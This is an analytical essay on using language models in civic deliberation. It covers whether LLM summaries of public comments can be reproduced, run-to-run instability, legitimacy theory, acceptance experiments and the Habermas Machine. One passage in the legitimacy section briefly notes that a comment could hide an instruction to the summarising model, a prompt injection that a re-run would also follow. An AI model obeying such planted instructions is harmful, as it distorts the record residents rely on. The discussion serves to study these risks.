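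They also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. The standard template for the model Llama 3.2 inserts the date into the prompt, so the prompt changed when a test ran past midnight. For up to 37.6% of problems, this alone made the output differ between chips. A county that wants others to be able to reproduce its summary would therefore have to publish everything the model received, including text that the software added without anyone noticing.

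Reproducing a model's output may not require the same type of chip that produced it. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and its intermediate results exactly matched theirs on parts of a model with four billion parameters.

Cankaya's estimate of the cost of checking also allows a rough test of Grossi's point about size. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. If Warren County's 3,940 ideas averaged 50 tokens, they would come to about 200,000 tokens. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would need

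2 × 10¹² × 2 × 10⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations

to read them once. At 60% of its peak speed, the server processor in Cankaya's estimate performs about 16 trillion operations per second, so it would finish in around seven hours. Cankaya expects imitating another chip's rounding to multiply the work by at least ten, which makes it about three days. The formula leaves out some of the work on long texts, and a tool like Sensemaker reads the comments more than once. The machine would also need about two terabytes of memory for the weights. A resident with a laptop could not do this, but a university or a funded auditor could. Trillions of parameters make a re-run expensive without making it infeasible.

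Access is the harder obstacle. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, but a company with a closed model keeps the weights and lets users send requests to its servers. Gemini is closed, so the resident can't repeat the county's computation however much she can spend. She can send the same comments to Google again, but Google chooses the model version, the chips and the batch. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that a vendor can also change or withdraw a model. The county then can't reproduce its own summary either, even if it kept every comment and instruction.

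Google could repeat the run for the county if it had kept the old version and the necessary records, but the public would then have to trust the company whose work is in question. Syed and colleagues make this objection to any platform that runs on one operator's servers, because nobody else can inspect the machine to check the operator's claim that its results are reproducible. Letting an independent auditor use the stored weights would meet part of the objection without making the weights public.

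Publishing a model's weights doesn't let others reproduce its training. Hatta lists what determines the weights: the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software and the hardware. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading how open a model is, gives its top grade only to releases that include the raw training data, intermediate versions and logs. Even with these, someone who repeats the training may not get the same weights. Researchers have reproduced the weights of several deep-learning models by recording and replaying the sources of randomness, but the cost alone prevents nearly everyone from repeating the training of a large language model.

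An outsider can reproduce a summary without repeating the model's training, because the weights can serve as a fixed input. The origin of the weights still matters, because almost none of the text used to train the model came from the county's debate. Even an outsider who reproduced the housing summary exactly could not check whether the training data had biased it against renters.

### Whether a second summary covers the same subjects

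Most organisers will use a hosted model on its default settings, so the wording will vary from run to run. That would matter little if the volunteers got the same information from every version.

The closest test so far used customer feedback. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight leading models the same 100 records and asked three questions ten times each, such as what the five main reasons for the feedback were. They compared the lists of themes from each pair of runs with a measure they call theme churn:

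churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Here K₁ and K₂ are the lengths of the two lists and M is the number of themes that appear in both. Two lists of five that share two themes have a churn of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The most stable model, Claude Fable 5, had an average churn of 0.62, meaning that only about two themes in five reappeared. The least stable, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.88.

Some of this churn reflects differences in wording. Software decided whether two themes were the same by comparing their names, and a looser standard lowered the churn of Claude Fable 5 from 0.55 to 0.36 in a second set of runs. But churn grew with the number of records. Under the original standard, it rose to 0.62 with 1,000 records and 0.73 with 5,000, although few runs at the largest size produced a usable answer. Better instructions did not solve the problem, as Claude Opus 4.8 still had a churn of 0.77 on 1,000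 records when told to use standard labels and fixed rules for breaking ties. Splitting the records into ten parts and combining the results slightly increased churn.

A fixed list of themes helped far more. When the same model worked from records that a system had already sorted into lasting themes, churn fell to 0.10, and any theme that appeared in two runs had the same count in both. Bagal and colleagues caution that rebuilding the list could bring the instability back at an earlier stage, so a county's summary might be stable only while its list of themes stayed the same.

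A model can also select about the same number of items on each run while changing its decisions on individual items. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records for relevance twice. It kept 493 the first time and 509 the second, but its decisions differed on 94 records. At the same rate of disagreement, a platform moderating comments this way would reach a different decision on about one comment in twelve on a second run, and it couldn't detect this from the number of accepted comments.

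People also disagree, but sometimes less than repeated runs of a model do. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compares lists of the legal issues in 50 court judgments, and reports an agreement score of 88.1% between two human experts and 78.3% between two runs of the same model. Consistency also depends on the type of question. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), the answers from eight runs on a single research paper had an average similarity of 0.92 on factual questions, such as those about publication details, but 0.66 across all 44 questions. Summarizing a public debate is more like answering an open-ended question, because the model has to judge which of thousands of remarks to include.

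None of these tests used comments from a public consultation, so the exact rates may not apply to one. They do suggest that a hosted model could have given the county any of several different summaries. A cautious organiser could generate ten summaries and report how many contained each theme.

### What an identical re-run would explain

Suppose the county had used an open model and published the right records, and an auditor reproduced the housing summary word for word. The resident would know that the published comments and instructions produce this text and that nobody rewrote it afterwards, but she couldn't tell whether the organisers had tried twenty prompts or seeds and published the version they liked best, unless they had announced the prompt and seed before voting closed.

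She also wouldn't know why the summary mentions homelessness. When two continuations are nearly tied, rounding can decide between them. Fixing the order of additions makes that choice repeatable, but it is still arbitrary. A deterministic run can also hide useful information, because ten varying summaries would have shown which themes were only just included.

A reproducible summary can still be unfair, because a deterministic model that under-represents some views would do so every time it summarized the same opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about public questions and reports that their summaries tend to under-represent minority views.

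With a repeatable model, the auditor could delete the comments about homelessness, run the model again and see what changes, without wondering whether a busy server caused the difference. The results may still be hard to interpret. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had groups of language models deliberate on 12 policy scenarios. Exact re-runs gave identical results, but small changes in wording that kept the meaning often changed the final recommendation. One summary from one model may be less sensitive than a long exchange between several. If it isn't, deleting a comment could change the summary for reasons unrelated to what the comment said, and the auditor would need to test many variations to tell whether the content mattered.

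Syed and colleagues observe that someone who objects to a selection made by a short published rule can dispute either an input, which anyone can check, or the policy, which people can argue about. Hatta concedes that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, and proposes checking the procedure that produced it instead. Asking the model for an explanation only produces more generated text to check.

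Grossi's premise therefore needs to be split into two claims, one about repeating a computation and one about following the reasons for its output. An outsider can't re-run a closed model because the vendor controls access to it. With an open model and good records, a re-run is an engineering task whose cost has fallen quickly since 2025. The trillions of parameters do make it hard to follow the reasons for an output, and none of the methods for repeating a computation removes that difficulty.

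## Why an unrepeatable computation might weaken legitimacy

Suppose Warren County's summary had reported that residents mostly wanted new roads, and officials had then spent the money on roads instead of affordable homes. Renters could fairly ask why they should accept this. Grossi assumes that officials can justify the result only if others can replicate the computation behind it. Other writers' arguments could support this assumption, but most of them support a demand for reasons, which a repeatable computation might not supply.

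### Legitimacy and acceptance

A process has perceived legitimacy if people accept it, whether or not they have good reason to. A council can have legitimacy without perceived legitimacy, or the reverse. Residents might reject a fair slate because of a false rumour about the software, or accept a slate that an official had secretly edited. Starke and Lünich warn in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* that voters may reject a system even if it produces good decisions and officials run it transparently and fairly.

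Some scholars use "legitimacy" to mean only acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines it as a widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri's main example is social media platforms, which let far more people publish but still faced a crisis of trust because the public questioned why a few companies should set the rules for speech. Grossi's argument concerns what organisers can justify, so a survey of attitudes can't confirm or refute it. But surveys matter to a county that adopts his rule hoping residents will accept its decisions more readily.

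Legitimacy can also come from different stages of a process, which Starke and Lünich separate using three terms from research on the EU. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and influence, throughput legitimacy from the fairness and openness of the procedure that turns their input into policy, and output legitimacy from how well the results serve them. In Warren County, input legitimacy would depend on who the 7,890 participants were and whether they could affect anything, throughput legitimacy on how the organisers turned a million reactions into a summary, and output legitimacy on whether the plan improves the county.

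Replicability contributes to throughput legitimacy, while capability contributes mainly to output legitimacy but can also affect input legitimacy. A machine translator lets people take part who otherwise couldn't, and a summary that leaves out renters reduces their influence even if the organisers produced it openly. A county that gives up capability under Grossi's rule may therefore be losing one kind of legitimacy to gain another.

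### A reason that losers can check

The most direct argument for the rule comes from *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, by the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024). People with opposed interests have to keep living together after one side loses, and Lazar and Manuali think transparent procedures make this easier because they give the losers an obvious reason to accept defeat. Everyone understands a majority vote, so people who watched the vote and lost have a strong reason to accept the result, though not a decisive one, especially if they belong to a minority that keeps losing.

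A published selection rule can work similarly. In the invented matrix of six residents, picking the two ideas with the most approvals leaves out the riverfront park that Ella and Finn want. The organiser can show them the matrix and the rule, and they can count the approvals themselves. They may still object that the rule is unfair, but they know exactly what it is and can campaign for a different one next time.

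Now suppose a language model reads the same ideas and votes and writes that residents want better transport. Ella asks why the park is missing. As Lazar and Manuali point out, no explicit function leads from the participants' preferences to this statement, so the organiser can't show her how the ideas and votes led to it. The organiser also can't guarantee that only the participants' views influenced it. The model may be biased, or someone may have hidden an instruction to the model in a comment, an attack known as prompt injection. People have more to gain from such an attack when the decision is important.

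Lazar and Manuali thought such output was probably not reproducible. An open model and good records can make it reproducible, but a repeat run would follow any instruction hidden in the comments, just as the original did. Someone with all the comments could search for one, but a repeat run still wouldn't show Ella how her approval of the park counted. Under the approval rule, she can see that it added one to the park's total. Fake accounts could distort that total, but she would know that any interference must be in the table of votes. The argument from losers' acceptance therefore depends mostly on whether people can follow the procedure, and being able to repeat it is only part of that.

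The argument applies more strongly to systems that produce a verdict for the group, which is where Lazar and Manuali direct it, than to some other functions. They are more hopeful about summaries of consultations, because officials who can process more text can hear from more people. Their main condition is that the summaries be accurate. Any summary is likely to help one side more than another, and if its accuracy is easy to dispute, the side it hurts has an excuse to dismiss it. In Warren County, volunteers added their own analysis to the summary before elected officials decided anything, so residents who disliked the outcome could still argue with identifiable people. Those residents would have less recourse if officials treated a machine-written consensus statement as the residents' decision.

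### Scrutiny of public power

A county acts with public authority, so it also owes an explanation to citizens who never used the platform. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that opaque algorithms make it hard for citizens to scrutinise how governments use their power and to hold anyone responsible. This supports Grossi's worry about large models. But Pamuk doesn't think opening up the model is enough, because most people can't interpret what they would find. They depend on experts, who often work for the companies that build these systems. Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole, including why they set it up, what they designed it to achieve, and who gains and loses from it.

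One of Pamuk's examples is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in the UK after the Covid-19 pandemic forced exams to be cancelled. It used each school's past results and the ranking of students within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. People could then trace the unequal results to those choices, and two senior officials resigned after public protests.

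This algorithm used no machine learning, and the education secretary had authorised it. A simple method with legal authority can evidently still lose public support. Pamuk thinks people could have learned from a list of variables and weights that school size played a role, but not whether it should have.

A county could justify its use of a language model in the same way. It could explain why it asked for a summary by topic and report how well the summary covered small groups. But it would find it harder to link its choices to their effects. Anyone can work out how the slate changed if the county adopts the method of equal shares to protect minorities, whereas the county would have to test a model's output to find out whether an instruction to give minorities due weight had worked.

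Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that a system's accuracy improves decisions only if people know when to rely on the system, and often they don't. He is responding to philosophers who think that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. In one experiment he describes, people who tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews on their own were right 55.5% of the time. Those advised by a system with 86% accuracy were right only 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, professional recruiters did worse and put in less effort with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one. Volunteers who read a county's summary could make either mistake, ignoring a good summary or trusting it so much that they never open the comments.

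Buijsman adds that even when the results are good, people need to be given reasons so that they can correct mistakes and argue their own case. But he concedes that current techniques for explaining neural networks have done little to improve people's decisions. He therefore requires an explanation of the decision, not of the software. An insurer, for example, can let an opaque system approve claims if an employee independently reviews the rest, because the employee can then explain any rejection. By this standard, a county may use a language model as long as officials can explain their decision without relying on the model's output.

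Pamuk and Buijsman want someone to be able to give reasons for a decision, but they don't require that outsiders be able to repeat the computation. A county could give reasons for some decisions that involved an unrepeatable computation, so Grossi's claim that nobody can justify what nobody can replicate is too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that repeating a computation lets outsiders check whether the reason they were given is the true one. For example, if a county says it chose the five comments with the most approvals, a recount will confirm or refute this.

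### Human facilitators can't be replicated either

Facilitators and note-takers have long done the work that platforms now give to software. Nobody can replicate the judgment a facilitator uses to pick the next speaker or a note-taker uses to decide what to write down. If Grossi's claim were right as it stands, nobody could justify the results of an ordinary public meeting.

Lazar and Manuali reply that human summarisers, unlike a language model, can be held accountable for their errors. They add that human biases tend to cancel out over many trials, whereas the same bias in a language model can affect a vast number of summaries.

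A small calculation shows when errors cancel out. Suppose several note-takers each estimate what percentage of a debate was about housing, and the organiser averages their estimates. If they share a bias b, and their individual errors are independent with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of n estimates is

b² + σ²/n

In an invented example, note-takers share a bias of 2 percentage points, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 6. A language model has a bias of 5 points, and its runs vary with a standard deviation of 3. The expected squared error is 40 for one note-taker and 34 for one run of the model, so the model does slightly better. Averaging nine of each reduces the error to 8 for the note-takers but only to 26 for the model, because averaging doesn't remove the 5-point bias that all its runs share.

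So this part of the reply works for organisers who use many independent note-takers. A county that hires one consultant to write its report has no range of biases to average out, and note-takers with similar backgrounds may share a large bias. The reply is stronger across many counties, because if a hundred of them use the same model, the same groups may lose out in all of them.

The point about accountability is less clear-cut. A note-taker can respond to complaints and be dismissed for distorting the record, but officials can also answer for software they chose, as the resignations over A-level grades show. Buijsman discusses the risk that the person in charge blames the system and nobody can say why it went wrong. Leaving a person in charge of each intervention can reduce that risk. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform where software flags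 contributions that may be toxic, and human supervisors decide whether and how to intervene. The platform's developers consider experiments with AI analysis of a deliberation's outcomes "relatively safe" by comparison. Grossi's rule would call for more caution with the AI analysis, since a skewed analysis could influence everyone who relies on it.

### Few citizens would repeat anything

A sceptic could point out that hardly any resident would download the votes and run the code, so being able to replicate the result makes no difference to most people.

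A defender of requiring repeatable computations can argue that it is enough if the losing side can repeat them. A tenants' association needs only one member who can check the count, and its other members may trust that person more than they trust the county. Organisers who know that an opponent could expose them also have a reason to be careful, even if nobody checks. This argument favours simple algorithms, because a tenants' association can probably find someone who uses spreadsheets but may not be able to pay to re-run a large model.

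Expert checks can settle only some disputes. Pamuk describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score the risk that a child will be maltreated. The county published much of its data and methods and invited outside evaluations. Researchers still reached different conclusions about whether the tool is racially biased, and no public forum has resolved the disagreement. The tool's critics were mainly arguing about fairness, which repeating a computation can't settle.

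### Reasons for a decision, or the workings of a tool

Perhaps people who lose need to know what officials decided, why, and who is responsible, and would gain little from knowing how the software works. Courts publish their reasons but not recordings of the judges' private discussions. Publishing everything could bury the important reasons in technical detail, and officials who know every remark will become public may avoid admitting doubt or changing their minds.

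Abiri similarly suggests that when nobody can explain each output, organisers can publish stable principles for what a system will and won't do, give short, plain-language reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and let people ask for an impartial review. Abiri also distinguishes opacity caused by a model's complexity from opacity caused by a company's secrecy. A county could reduce the second kind by choosing an open model.

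Relying on stated reasons is risky because officials can invent them after making a decision. An official who already wanted roads can cite a summary that happens to favour them. A repeatable computation protects against this only when the stated reason is a claim about the computation itself.

The objection is also stronger for decisions than for reports of public opinion. If the county builds roads because of traffic data, it can publish the data, and nobody needs to see the workings of a language model. But if it builds them because residents asked for them, the summary of residents' comments is its evidence. Officials then have to show that the summary is accurate, which they can do by checking it against the comments or by using a method that others can follow.

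Even when everyone can follow a method, there is still the question of who had the right to choose it. Abiri argues that the public should be able to see who wrote the rules, and that institutions the public already recognises should write them. If Warren County's elected officials debated and adopted equal shares, the method would have public authority that a vendor's default lacks. Grossi's rule doesn't cover this because it compares algorithms, not the people who choose them.

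### Judging a result without repeating it

Participants can read a statement and say whether they agree with it without knowing how it was produced. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* accepts that the opacity and unpredictability of language models can undermine legitimacy. But it argues that the Habermas Machine's simulated election combines participants' predicted rankings by a stated voting rule, which organisers could change to give minorities more weight. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

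Approval of this kind is real but limited evidence. In Fish and colleagues' *Generative Social Choice* experiment, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali stress the other 16%, and add that participants might have preferred statements they never saw. They also suspect that people would be harder to please if more depended on the result, and that people approve some statements because they are vague enough to hide disagreement.

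Participants also know their own views better than everyone else's. A renter can tell whether a summary includes her point about rents, but to tell whether it gives that point the right weight among 3,940 ideas, she would have to read the others. The Habermas Machine tended to give minority views too much weight after participants criticised its first statements. Researchers found this by analysing the statements, and it wouldn't have been obvious to someone who simply liked the result. Organisers can make participants' approval a formal step, but that moves the decision from the model to a vote.

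### Experiments on acceptance

Three experiments have measured how the use of AI affects people's acceptance of collective decisions or their willingness to take part. One is Starke and Lünich's. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) studies people on the losing side of a decision, and *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) studies attitudes to AI in public debates.

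| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and Lünich | 572 members of an unpaid online panel, surveyed in German in 2019 | Whether politicians, an AI system or both together set the EU budget | AI alone scored lower than politicians on every measure |
| Fulay and colleagues | 181 crowd workers in the US | Whether people gave an interview to an AI, and whether they saw a display of other people's views | The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations |
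| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | 1,850 German adults, with quotas to match the population, in 2025 | Whether AI or a person carried out a task in a deliberation | AI reduced willingness to take part by 0.30 points and rated quality by 0.29 |

Starke and Lünich gave everyone a short text about the EU budget and the same chart of how the EU would divide the money, and varied only the account of who decided. On a measure built from five-point questions, respondents rated input legitimacy 0.49 lower when an AI system decided alone than when politicians did, and 0.26 lower when politicians passed what the AI had suggested. They rated the procedure 0.35 lower when the AI decided alone, but about the same when politicians passed its suggestion as when politicians decided alone. They were also less willing to accept the same budget when it came from the AI.

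This suggests that people judge a result partly by how it was produced. But the AI-only version removed elected politicians altogether, a much larger change than replacing one algorithm with another on a platform whose results go to officials. The version in which politicians kept the final say is more like Warren County's, and it lowered only input legitimacy.

Fulay and colleagues studied people who had lost a vote, the situation that matters most for Lazar and Manuali's argument. Participants voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and the system always announced the outcome they opposed. Some had first given a 45-minute or so voice interview to an AI. Some saw a display that placed other people according to their predicted support for the proposal and played clips of them describing their experiences.

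People who saw the display understood the decision better and trusted it more. Their willingness to abide by it was 0.34 standard deviations higher, though this estimate is less certain. The effect on trust was much smaller, about 0.18 standard deviations, among those who had also given an interview. The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when they lost. In follow-up conversations, some participants who hadn't seen the display called the process a "black box" or thought it was rigged, and wanted to know who had voted which way and why. But understanding the rule didn't satisfy everyone who lost. One participant who had seen the display objected that majority support was "not a reason" for a policy.

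The display increased participants' trust in the decision even though a language model had predicted everyone's position on the display. The researchers had also chosen which people to show so that the average predicted support matched an outcome fixed in advance. This was a reasonable way to study how people respond to losing, but it means that participants placed more trust in a decision that no real vote had produced. A county could likewise use a persuasive display to make its process seem more legitimate without making it more legitimate.

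Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described 12 tasks to respondents, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each person read about six of them, three done by AI and three by people. On average, using AI instead of people slightly lowered willingness to take part (by about 0.15 standard deviations) and rated quality (by about 0.22). Respondents were especially wary of AI for summarising, organising arguments and combining opinions, the tasks researchers tend to think AI does best. For fact-checking, they rated AI about the same as people.

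The losses were larger than average among sceptics of AI, while respondents who saw large benefits in it treated it much like a human facilitator. A platform that advertises its use of AI could therefore lose sceptics in particular, which would weaken its input legitimacy however well the software worked.

These respondents only read descriptions, and people who use such tools may react differently. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a test by Behrendt and colleagues on the platform adhocracy+, in which a module that recommended comments increased participation. It also improved users' view of the quality of the debate without reducing their sense of autonomy. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience may make people more favourable, but note that most people have to decide whether to join before they have that experience.

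The three experiments compared AI with people, or a display with no display. None compared different types of algorithm, such as a voting rule with a language model, or a computation that outsiders could repeat with one they couldn't, so the effect of Grossi's rule on acceptance is untested. The dislike of AI could also extend to methods that the rule favours. If a county follows the European Commission's guidelines and describes Polis's clustering as AI, sceptical residents may avoid it just as they would avoid Gemini.

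A direct test would show all participants the same result, one they oppose. Some would hear that a published rule produced it, and others that a language model did. Within each of these two groups, only some would hear that an independent team had repeated the computation. If the type of algorithm changed acceptance by 0.15 standard deviations, researchers would need about 700 people in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

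## What deep learning adds to deliberation support

A few lines of code could have ranked Warren County's 3,940 ideas by approvals, but no voting rule could have summarized them by topic. So how much a county gives up by avoiding deep learning depends on what it needs the platform to do.

### Votes and words

| Function | What it works from | What a language model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Votes | A guess at who should see an idea that has no votes yet |
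| Slate or ranking | Votes | A check for ideas that repeat each other in different words |
| Opinion map | Votes | A description of each group |
| Text summary | Free text | A digest of everything participants wrote |
| Group statement | Free text | New wording that the group might endorse |
| Translation | Free text | Debate between people who share no language |
| Answering a participant | Free text | Explanations and questions suited to that person |

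A language model may add little to the functions that work from votes, but it could help when a proposal has no votes yet. Suppose a new resident joins the invented debate about buses, bike lanes and the park, and proposes an evening shuttle. A rule that uses only votes can't tell the shuttle apart from any other new idea. A language model can detect that it resembles night buses, and the platform could show it first to people who voted on those. Once a few dozen people have voted on the shuttle, the platform needs the model's guess less. If it kept using predicted votes, Grossi's objection to how Polis fills empty cells would apply here too.

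Votes also leave out reasons. A resident may write that she would take a night bus if it stopped at the hospital, but a vote for or against the bus doesn't record that condition. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* makes this criticism of Polis and Remesh, which can handle very large groups but may miss the reasoning people need to reach agreement. Older text-analysis software can sort comments into clusters, but an expert still has to interpret them and write the report.

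A language model could also answer participants' questions during a debate, explain a proposal, check a claim or ask questions that help someone put a view into words. So far this use has been proposed more than tested, and the conversation could steer people towards a conclusion. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that if the system adapts background material to each person's education, people in one debate may work from different facts. A printed briefing paper avoids this problem, but it can't answer questions its writers didn't expect.

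Some limits on participation remain whatever the software does. *Habermolt* points out that a faster mediator doesn't reduce the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the debate develops.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people with opposing views find common ground. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how rational discussion can lead to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure for groups of about five people that takes around 15 minutes per question:

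1. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows participants the candidates that come out on top.
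5. Participants rank the statements they see, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The machine uses the opinions, the winner and the critiques to produce revised statements, and participants rank these too. They then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule must handle nearly identical candidates, because a language model can easily write several versions of one statement. Suppose three of the five participants prefer any of three similar statements about buses to one about parking, while the other two prefer the parking statement. If only first choices counted and each bus supporter picked a different version, parking would win with two votes. The machine prevents this vote-splitting by using a rule such as the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Each bus statement beats parking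 three to two, so one of them wins.

Anyone with the rankings could repeat this count. But one neural network wrote the candidate statements and another predicted the rankings, so an outsider would need both models to check the rest. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election, made up of the predicted rankings and the vote, was the main reason groups endorsed the statements.

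A system that used two versions of Chinchilla, an older model, outperformed one that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is newer and larger. The researchers had trained the Chinchilla models on the preferences of earlier participants, while Gemini received instructions but no such training.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. These were the main comparisons:

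| Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 439 people in 75 groups | The machine's statement against one by a human mediator | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| 1,692 people in 349 groups | The revised statement against the original | Participants preferred the revised one 64–68% of the time |
| 245 people in 50 groups | Revision with and without access to the critiques | Groups ranked the version that used the critiques higher |
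| 372 people in 75 groups | Views before and after reading one another's opinions, with no mediator | Agreement did not change |
| 200 people representative of the UK | Views before and after using the machine | Agreement rose |

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed groups of six and picked one member of each at random as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and offered a generous bonus for each one that the group preferred. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more, even after the researchers allowed for their greater length (126 words on average, against 105). A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but its ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

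This is a modest lead over trained amateurs, and professional mediators might do better. The machine's lead in speed was much larger, as it produced statements in seconds while the amateurs needed several minutes.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Reading other people's opinions had no such effect.

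The procedure may explain much of this, whether a person or a machine mediates. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won. If that holds up, a council that meets with a dozen residents could get the same benefit from a good facilitator who collects opinions in private. The council would need the machine only for groups too large for a person to handle, but the researchers didn't test groups larger than five.

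One proposal for reaching larger numbers is to work in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But a view held by one resident in ten might have only one supporter at each table. If every table's statement left it out, the later rounds could not recover it.

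The small-group results are more reassuring about minorities. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Participants' own views were still more likely to move towards the majority than away from it.

The 200 representative participants met online for three weekly sessions in 2023, in a kind of citizens' assembly. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But the assembly heard from no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so if a group shares a false belief, the machine may produce a well-written statement of it.

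### Agreement as the goal

Critics object to the machine's aim more than to its performance. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design makes agreement a necessary outcome. He notes that Habermas called consensus unattainable. Habermas asked that people enter a discussion open to agreement, even if they never reach it. A group might learn something useful from finding that its members can't reconcile their positions, but the machine would still return a statement for them to endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar objection by Volpe.

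Participants also never talk to one another. They work alone at each of the four main steps, two spent writing and two judging what the machine wrote, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that much of the value of deliberation lies in friction between people. He points out that the researchers measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. Participants who think of the machine as neutral may also examine its statements less carefully.

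Palomo Hernández adds that a language model drafted the questions and the designers removed those they thought too provocative. He accepts that this problem is easier to fix, because a group could choose its own questions for the machine.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 paper by the machine's developers, responds to such criticisms. It defines common ground as claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they believe them. A statement could therefore say that residents agree on night buses but disagree about who should pay, and leave the second question to a vote. The paper presents the machine's output as a proposal for people to criticise, amend or reject, not as a binding policy.

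The developers defend private contributions by arguing that people may be more honest when others aren't watching. They concede that private mediation may build less trust and empathy, and say it is unclear whether people need that trust to accept an agreement and carry it out. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt they had influenced the result, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

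This reply answers part of the criticism, since people can endorse a statement because it accurately describes a disagreement. But the developers still trained the machine to win endorsement, and they warn that with large groups this could lead to short, bland statements. The experiments also can't show what participants lost by not talking, because even those who read one another's opinions had no conversation. A fair test would compare the machine with a well-run discussion and measure trust and respect as well as agreement.

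### Summaries and minority views

The 2023 experiments in which Small, Vendrov and colleagues used Claude on Polis conversations are now mainly of historical interest. One of their main difficulties was the limit on how much text the model could process at once. The largest such limits grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. A model can now process thousands of comments together, but it may still give some of them too little weight in its summary.

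*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes a large test of this. For each of ten public questions, the researchers asked 300 people in the US for their opinions and had five models write summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers could use it. The researchers trained a small scoring model on these ratings and used it to compare 18 language models.

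Overall scores ranged from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 0.609. By this measure, a county that used an open model so that outsiders could repeat its summary would lose very little. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. This is a reason for caution in a debate with thousands of contributions, although developers have since released stronger models than any in this test. Bagal and colleagues tested newer models, but they measured consistency between runs rather than how well minorities fared.

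To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing life. They asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and the average gaps were 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When they split the opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002.

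The two methods picked out largely different people. Many who felt they were in a minority had expressed uncertainty, such as wanting more data on tariffs, but this was a common response. Someone who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race had a rare opinion but didn't think it was rare. An organiser who wants to protect minorities therefore can't rely only on people to identify themselves.

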